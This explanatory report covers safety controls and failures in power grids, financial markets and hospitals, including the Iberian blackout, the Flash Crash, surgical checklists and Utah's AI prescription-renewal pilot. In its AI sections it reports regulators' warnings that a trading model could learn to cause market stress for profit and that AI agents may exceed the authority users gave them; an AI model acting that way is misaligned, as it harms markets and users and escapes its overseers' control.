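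Cascading blackouts still happened after standards became compulsory. On 8 September 2011, the loss of a single line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout affecting 2.7 million customers in the US Southwest and Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators had not kept the system within the N-1 rule, partly because they knew too little about their neighbours' networks.

### The 2025 Iberian blackout

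On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, reported the causes in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and generators can absorb it. But most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

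In the half hour before the blackout, operators were dealing with a different problem, oscillations in power and voltage. The Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines in Spain. This stopped the oscillations but left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped. They had to switch the reactors back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

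Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* follows the collapse from that minute. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and in the next two seconds another 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer, which is too fast for a rule that gives operators 30 minutes to recover to help.

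The safety margin for voltage was too small. Most of Europe runs its highest-voltage lines at no more than 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Some generators were allowed to disconnect at 435, and others disconnected below the level the rules required. The N-1 rule protects against the loss of one plant, but because many plants would disconnect at about the same voltage, a single voltage rise could remove dozens.

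Load shedding worked as designed but didn't help. Frequency fell to 48 hertz, according to Carbon Brief, and relays began disconnecting customers, but by then the cascade was nearly complete. Shedding load also reduces the flow on lines, which tends to raise voltage further, and it can cut off customers' rooftop solar panels.

Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The high voltage in Spain lasted 16 seconds, so it was too brief to count, according to an extract from the panel's report on the blog gruizlegal (2026).

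The panel's simulations showed that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's. Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia or on renewable energy. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that renewable plants can control voltage, but Spain's rules didn't require them to. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and faced no financial penalty for it.

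Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it asked for a new voltage-control rule in 2020. The regulator, CNMC, approved it on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. The rule lets renewable plants respond to instructions in real time, but the rollout has been slow. By January 2026, 334 installations had applied and 35 had passed the tests, according to CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026). In that resolution, CNMC raised the payments to attract more. By late October, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts, according to Acosta (2026) in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. Until more plants qualify, Red Eléctrica relies on extra gas-fired stations to steady the voltage, at consumers' expense.

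The expert panel also called for automatic control of shunt reactors, the 420-kilovolt limit, and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it left liability, which is still unresolved, to national authorities. CNMC (2026) maintains that the system already had the tools to guarantee supply on the day of the blackout. In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies, although Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* notes that the proceedings don't by themselves establish the cause. The first fines CNMC has proposed are for minor infringements and are capped at €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

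### Can preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

*Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), by Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues, starts from US records showing that large blackouts are rarer than small ones, but more common than one would expect if failures were independent. If blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, for instance, they do as much total damage as the smaller ones.

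Researchers used a computer model to simulate a power grid over many years. In the model, demand grows slowly, lines fail at random, and overloaded lines may also fail. After each blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were overloaded. The researchers then assumed that operators could handle a few overloaded lines, so that only larger disturbances could cause further failures. Small blackouts became less frequent, but large ones became more frequent. With fewer small blackouts to prompt upgrades, the simulated grid ran closer to its limits.

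The result depends heavily on the model's rule for when to strengthen a line. Real planners also build ahead of demand, and the N-1 rule requires them to add capacity before anything fails. The model also leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian cascade. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle showed that a similar pattern of sizes can arise in systems whose designers protected them well against common disturbances but poorly against rare ones, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the mechanism in Carreras and Dobson's model is at work.

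*Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite decades of investment. This fits the theory, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as rising demand, so the blackout record doesn't settle the matter. The practical danger is that engineers have less information about a grid's weak points when little goes wrong. The Iberian panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection, even on a normal day, which would provide some of this information without a blackout.

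### Limits on trading

Exchanges and regulators limit single orders, single firms, single shares and the whole market. These are the main protections, with US thresholds where they exist:

| Protection | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large, has an implausible price or would exceed the firm's credit limit | The broker's system blocks it |
| Kill switch | Staff or software detect a malfunction | The firm cancels all its open orders and stops sending new ones |
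| Price band | A large company's share price moves 5% from its average over the past five minutes | No trades outside the band; if the price doesn't return within 15 seconds, a five-minute pause |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous close | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| | The index falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |

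These limits restrict trading but don't ensure that people can pay for the trades they have made. That is the job of a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and pays one side if the other defaults. It collects collateral from its members and normally covers a default in this order:

1. The defaulting member's own collateral.
2. That member's contribution to a shared default fund.
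3. A slice of the clearing house's own capital.
4. The other members' contributions to the fund.
5. Further payments that the clearing house can demand from surviving members.

If that isn't enough, many clearing houses can cancel contracts or reduce the gains they owe to winning traders. Using the clearing house's own capital before the other members' money gives it a reason to demand enough collateral.

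In September 2018 a Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing after betting on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices. The loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this and the other members paid €107 million. The collateral and these payments kept the default from spreading, but Nasdaq's share was so small that members questioned whether it had enough reason to be careful.

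### The Flash Crash

Many current US trading limits date from 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed that afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

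High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program sold in fixed proportion to trading volume, so it sold faster even though these firms were absorbing few of the contracts. This made the disturbance worse, as the fixed proportion followed by the Spanish solar plants did.

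At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Shares had no equivalent protection. Many automated trading firms had stopped trading, which left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a cent. By then the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall, and even that would not have stopped trading so late in the day.

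Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Researchers still disagree about how much the one large seller mattered. The CFTC later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the official report had not mentioned, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

The SEC responded with trading pauses for individual stocks, lower thresholds for market-wide halts, and a plan for a common audit trail of orders. It also required brokers to set pre-trade limits. Price bands later replaced the single-stock pauses.

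### Knight Capital

The rule on pre-trade limits had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order, a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight was installing new software in late July 2012. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, and a later change had disabled the counter that tracked when an order was complete.

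When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders to fill them long after they were complete. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but didn't have.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. One of Knight's internal accounts had a $2 million limit, but no system stopped trading when it was exceeded. An automatic block could have stopped the faulty trading within moments.

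The SEC fined Knight $12 million. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and a competitor merged with it the following year. Because Knight could pay, its shareholders absorbed the loss and the clearing house did not draw on its shared fund.

### Do halts calm a market?

A trading halt gives people time to check for errors, find buyers and collect money. But the prospect of a halt may also make them sell sooner, while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model in 1994 that it could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

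The best-known example is China, which on 4 January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first to the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. Trading paused for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points, and 24 minutes after trading resumed, the Dow reached the 550-point limit that closed the market.

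We can't tell from these cases what would have happened without a halt. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin, 1994) compared halts in individual shares with periods when prices had moved just as much but trading continued. On the first full trading day afterwards, volatility was 50% to 115% higher following a halt than following one of these periods, though the comparison can't fully account for the news that caused the halts. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, 2019) found that the pauses introduced after the Flash Crash interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

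In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, US shares fell 7% on four days, triggering a trading halt each time. They never reached the second threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading, but prices fell further after some of them, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed down 12%. The US thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so traders had less reason to rush to sell after the first halt.

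Halts can also spread trouble between markets. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times across 471 US shares and exchange-traded funds. Without prices for the shares a fund held, traders couldn't tell what the fund was worth, so some funds fell much further than their holdings. The evidence is better for brief pauses that interrupt a malfunction, like the five-second pause in 2010, than for long ones meant to calm frightened investors.

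### Who pays for containment?

When a grid operator sheds load, the people who lose power usually had nothing to do with the failure. Utilities choose them by their place on the network, try to spare hospitals and seldom pay compensation. But everyone pays for spare capacity. Spanish consumers are now paying for extra gas-fired generation, and the regulator has penalised Red Eléctrica for using so much of it. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports an 84% cut in the company's performance payment for 2025. An operator that faces penalties both for blackouts and for expensive precautions needs clear guidance on how much to spend on preventing blackouts.

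Clearing houses put more of the cost on the people who took the risk. Members know before they trade the order in which losses will be covered, and whoever defaults pays first. But in an extreme case an exchange may change who loses. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in a few hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. The exchange cancelled about $12 billion of that morning's trades because it feared that demands for collateral would bankrupt several members. This protected firms that had bet on a lower price and deprived traders on the other side of their profits. The hedge fund Elliott sued for $456 million, and the English courts ruled for the exchange.

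Households can't choose their blackout risk the way trading firms choose their exposure, so grid operators have a stronger reason to rotate cuts fairly. The deaths in Texas show how much harm unequal cuts can do. In finance, fairness depends more on whether the exchange follows rules that traders could know in advance.

### AI that runs grids or trades

Automatic relays and trading programs already act faster than people can. Authorities are now considering what changes when these programs learn their own strategies or plan their own steps. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might make the same trades at the same time and so amplify a shock. It added that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Pre-trade limits and kill switches can stop one firm's model from trading too much, but many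 models could still sell at the same time while each stays within its limits.

The US brokerage regulator FINRA warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that firms can't easily trace a decision. It suggested restricting and monitoring what agents can access, which is close to what brokers already do with trading programs. In January 2026 a UK parliamentary committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests that simulate a market shock driven by AI.

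In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in the systems that control physical equipment, including power grids. They advised operators to keep a person responsible for decisions, to plan for the AI's failure, and not to let large language models make safety decisions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI agents in power systems and three other fields. It found too little human oversight in all four, no standard way to evaluate whether an agent is trustworthy, and no guarantee that an agent would stay safe in unfamiliar conditions.

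Human approval suits planning for the next day or hour, but it could not have stopped a cascade that took 24 seconds. The panel's remedy was simple automatic voltage control at each plant. An AI system that supervised many plants could undermine this protection if it could change all their settings at once, because one bad instruction would then be a common-cause failure. Before connecting such a system, operators could apply the logic of the N-1 rule by testing whether the grid would survive the worst set of commands the system could send.

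## Do checklists and fixed procedures prevent harm in hospitals?

Hospital staff usually have time to check what they are about to do, and some of their most serious errors are simple, such as forgetting an antibiotic or operating on the wrong knee. A written procedure means that staff don't have to remember every step while tired or interrupted, and it makes the team pause while it can still correct a mistake. It also gives junior staff grounds to object, because a nurse who points out a missed step is applying the hospital's rules rather than questioning the surgeon's skill.

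### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation. The World Health Organization (WHO) version has 19 items. The team goes through some of them aloud before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm who the patient is and where on the body they will operate, introduce themselves by name, check whether the patient needs antibiotics, and count the sponges and instruments.

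Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published the first large test in 2009. They recorded what happened to 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, introduced the checklist, and then followed another 3,955. Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes during the same months could have caused some of the improvement.

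A larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry began publishing each hospital's checklist use in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, a range that includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving found in the eight-hospital study.

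Day surgery doesn't explain why the Ontario results differed from those of the eight-hospital study. It made up about 60% of the Ontario procedures, and because deaths in day surgery are rare, a checklist can prevent fewer of them. But among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate before hospitals adopted the checklist was 1.71%, close to the starting rate in the eight-hospital study, and it fell only to 1.58%.

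A randomised trial had more favourable results. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that specialties still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the drop in deaths could have been due to chance. The trial's weaknesses are that it covered only two hospitals and that staff knew when they were using the checklist.

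Tom Abbott, Rupert Pearse and colleagues (2018) pooled 11 studies of about 450,000 patients and found 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications with a checklist, though results varied widely between studies. In their new data on 44,814 patients in 27 countries, patients whose teams used a checklist had about half the odds of dying but just as many complications. Since a checklist is supposed to work mainly by preventing complications, this suggests that the hospitals using one differed in other ways too.

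Later reviews have had little better evidence. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, published in 2024, covers 13 studies. Five compared outcomes before and after introducing a checklist, and the other eight followed groups of patients without assigning the checklist at random.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids, but bacteria can enter the blood through it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, asked intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to follow five steps:

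1. Wash hands.
2. Cover the patient with sterile drapes and wear a sterile gown, gloves, mask and cap.
3. Clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
4. Avoid the groin if possible.
5. Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

Each unit had a checklist and a cart with all the supplies, and staff stopped a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. In the 103 units that reported data, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months.

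This study also lacked a control group. Forty-eight of the units had no data from before the programme, and nobody measured how often staff followed the five steps. The units were also running a programme to improve their safety culture, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the checklist's. They argued that infections had not fallen as much outside Michigan during the same period.

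England then tried to repeat the result through a programme called Matching Michigan, in which 215 intensive care units supplied data and groups of units joined at different times (Julian Bion and colleagues, 2013). In adult units, the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days over 20 months. But rates were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined, and the decline didn't accelerate after staff received the training. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme didn't target them.

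Without the staggered start, England's figures would have seemed to repeat Michigan's results. Instead, they show that the programme added little to whatever was already reducing infections. They don't prove that the five steps are useless, because English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections and many may have been following the steps.

A US trial gives better evidence that such a programme can help. Jill Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 45 intensive care units to start the programme at once or several months later. The infection rate fell from 4.48 to 1.33 in the first group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the waiting group. Because the first group started with a higher rate, some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad period.

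### What explains the gains and the failures?

Hospitals can report full compliance with a checklist even when staff skip many of its checks. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of procedures after June 2010, a figure that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted in a commentary summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a US children's hospital that reported 100% compliance. Teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks due before the first cut, and no team carried out all of them.

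The link between compliance and outcomes is harder to measure. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, but not among the others. A checklist alone could hardly cause a drop that large. Teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when patients are already in greater danger, and that probably accounts for much of the difference.

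**Improvement already under way** is the most likely explanation for England's falling infection rates. It can't explain Ontario's result, because a general improvement would have made the checklist look more effective than it was. In Scotland, George Ramsay and colleagues (2019) studied 6.8 million hospital admissions for surgery between 2000 and 2014. Death rates had hardly changed before hospitals introduced the checklist, then fell during its introduction, and patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement. That makes a general trend less likely, but Scottish hospitals were running a wider safety programme at the same time.

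**Publication bias.** A review that pools published studies can't fully correct for unpublished ones. Of 101 Ontario hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant results. If only the six hospitals with fewer complications had published their results, readers would have seen consistent success. In 2013, a year before the Ontario study, *Surgical checklists* described evaluations of the WHO checklist as "overwhelmingly positive".

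The hospitals in Haynes's study improved even though their teams often missed checklist items, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the checklist or the accompanying change in culture deserves the credit. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied US veterans' hospitals that trained surgical teams to speak up and hold checklist-guided briefings. Surgical deaths fell by 18% over a year in the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and by 7% in the 34 that had not. The comparison supports the idea that teamwork matters, although the hospitals didn't receive the training in random order.

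Culture and checklists may not be separate causes, since one purpose of a checklist is to make it normal for a nurse to interrupt a surgeon. The evidence supports using a checklist when it gets staff to take effective steps they would otherwise miss. Ontario's experience gives little reason to expect much benefit from merely requiring hospitals to report that they use one.

### Limits, warnings and training

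Even a good checklist relies on people to follow it. Safety engineers therefore use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks protections by how little they depend on anyone's attention or memory. This is how it applies to drugs given into a vein, with the strongest control first:

| Control | Example | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Keep concentrated potassium, which can stop the heart, off the wards | The pharmacy supplying diluted bags |
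| Physical or software limit | A pump refuses any dose above a maximum | A correct maximum, and no way around it |
| Warning or checklist | A pump sounds an alert but accepts the dose | Someone taking notice and stopping |
| Training | Nurses take a course on calculating doses | Nurses remembering it months later |

An infusion pump delivers a drug at whatever rate a nurse enters, so a misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold overdose. "Smart" pumps contain a library of drugs with soft and hard dose limits. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit blocks the dose.

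Patricia Trbovich and colleagues (2010) tested hard and soft dose limits in a simulated ward, where 24 nurses programmed pumps from orders that contained planted errors. When the dose exceeded a hard limit, 75% of the nurses corrected it, compared with 38% with a pump that had no limits. Soft limits made no detectable difference.

In practice, ward staff can avoid both kinds of limit by programming the pump without the drug library. Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues (2005) switched the safety software on and off in alternating periods for 744 heart-surgery patients. Serious medication errors were no rarer with the software on (2.41 per 100 days of pump use) than with it off (2.03). Nurses bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions and often overrode the alerts.

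Override rates vary with the drug and the ward, but hospitals that examine their pump records often find that staff override most soft-limit alerts. Many of these decisions are reasonable, because a limit that suits most patients may be too low for a very sick one. But when false warnings are frequent, staff learn to dismiss true ones too. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, recommends that hospitals use the pump's drug library for at least 95% of infusions. Hospitals can also remove unhelpful alerts, or connect pumps to the electronic prescription so that nobody has to type the dose.

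### Testing medical AI in each hospital

Much of the AI used in hospitals produces warnings, and staff can ignore those too. One widely used program, made by the records company Epic, was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues (2021) checked its predictions for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert setting they tested, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic released a revised version the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

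That case is the main argument for local testing, in which a hospital checks a model on its own patients before and during use. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance recommending such testing. The voluntary guidance also advises hospitals to make named leaders responsible for AI and to share safety events confidentially. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

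### Approving changes before they happen

Medical AI raises the same problem as machine learning in aircraft, because retraining a model can change any part of its behaviour. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve some changes in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

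In the plan, the manufacturer describes each intended change, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It also sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and it assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release new versions without applying again, but only if they pass the agreed tests and don't give the device a new purpose.

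The FDA is therefore approving a test for future models that it hasn't seen, and that test has to be demanding. Suppose a plan requires software to detect strokes in at least 90% of 200 scans from stroke patients. A version that detects 180 strokes would pass, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. If the developer tries many versions on the same 200 scans, a poor one may eventually pass by luck. Larger test sets, new scans for each update and monitoring after release all reduce this risk.

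### An AI agent that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent made by the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state had agreed to waive some licensing rules for a year, on terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agent confirms the patient's identity, checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, symptoms and other medicines. It then approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug or refers the patient to a physician.

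The agent may renew only 192 listed drugs and may not start a treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. It works as a hard limit if separate software enforces it, but some errors could still cause major harm. The listed drugs include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Deciding which patients are too complicated for automatic renewal is a weaker safeguard, because it depends partly on the agent's own assessment. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

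Physicians review less as the pilot proceeds. The last column uses the same calculation as for aircraft software and assumes that each patient has one renewal and that review catches every serious error.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Highest serious-error rate consistent with none found (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
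| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both phases |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number sampled |

Even if the agent had a perfect record through the second phase, it could therefore still make 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals. In the third phase, monthly reviewers would miss at least nine out of ten individual errors, though they could still notice a common type. The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the agent, but its listed benchmarks include no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

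Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about 6% of all cases, the agent would have renewed a prescription that the physician would not have approved as recommended. A disagreement isn't necessarily dangerous, and about three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system also found possible weaknesses.

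*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, called the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board disagreed and asked the state in March to halt it. The board's head said they had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was still true in July, when Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon, so the results up to then are weak evidence of how safely the agent would work without that check. Whether the system needs FDA approval as a medical device is also unresolved.

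Utah added three more pilots in October, covering refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Unlike a renewal, a first prescription doesn't start from a clinician's earlier decision that the drug suited the patient. If physicians stop reviewing first prescriptions, the pharmacist may be the only professional who checks the choice of drug before the patient takes it.

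## How do industries collect evidence of failure, and how much do they miss?

Hospitals, airlines and exchanges can correct only the failures they find out about. Their evidence comes from automatic recordings and from people's reports. Recordings don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they cover only what the equipment's designers chose to measure. People can explain why something happened or describe a danger that no instrument measures, but they may also forget, misjudge or keep quiet.

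### Automatic records

These are the main automatic records in US aviation, electricity supply and share trading:

| Record | What it captures | How long it lasts | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | At least 88 measurements on modern airliners, including speed, height and the position of the controls | The last 25 hours | Accident investigators and the airline |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls and alarms | The last two hours on many airliners | Accident investigators, who may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the sound |
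| Grid disturbance monitor | Voltage, current and frequency at important points, and the moment each switch opens | At least ten days | The equipment's owner and, on request, grid coordinators and NERC |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Every order for listed shares and options, from its arrival to its execution or cancellation | At least five years | The SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, for regulatory purposes |

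Flight recorders don't always preserve the evidence investigators need. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. Later that year Congress required airlines to fit 25-hour voice recorders by 2030. Recorders can also lose power. Both recorders on a Jeju Air 737 stopped about four minutes before it crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024.

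Investigators also need the clocks on different machines to agree. After the 2003 blackout, they had to work through thousands of records to establish the order of events, because many grid recorders didn't keep a common time. North American standards now require these recorders to be accurate to within two milliseconds. In share trading, regulators took almost five months to reconstruct the Flash Crash from the records of separate exchanges and firms, so the SEC ordered a single audit trail.

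Who can see a record, and how they can use it, depends on what it is for. The FAA may not use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences, which makes it easier for pilots to accept being recorded. Many airlines also analyse data from routine flights for problems such as landing approaches flown too fast, and the FAA sees the results only after the airline has removed anything that identifies the crew. Market regulators want to catch manipulators as well as explain market crashes, so their audit trail links each order to a code identifying the customer.

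Instruments seldom show what people were thinking. The data recorder from Lion Air Flight 610 showed MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. Investigators needed the voice recorder to learn how the pilots had interpreted this, and divers found it eleven weeks after the crash. When a flight has a near miss but lands normally, the voice recording is usually overwritten unless someone reports the incident.

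### One report's path through NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United had shared the warning only within the company. The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA then asked NASA to run the programme, because it recognised that people would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in 1976.

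In 2023 NASA sent out an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, near a radio beacon in the Midwest. Pilots' charts and controllers' charts showed different directions for it. A pilot who noticed such a discrepancy, perhaps after turning the wrong way, would set off this process:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews can file reports too.
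2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert that doesn't identify the pilot.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may phone the pilot with questions.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, which serves as proof of filing, and deletes the identifying details from its own records.
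5. If analysts chose the report for fuller study, a coded version enters a public database. NASA destroys the original.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who filed a report until it returns the part of the form with their name. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA for the name, nor is NASA allowed to give it to the FAA. But if a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.

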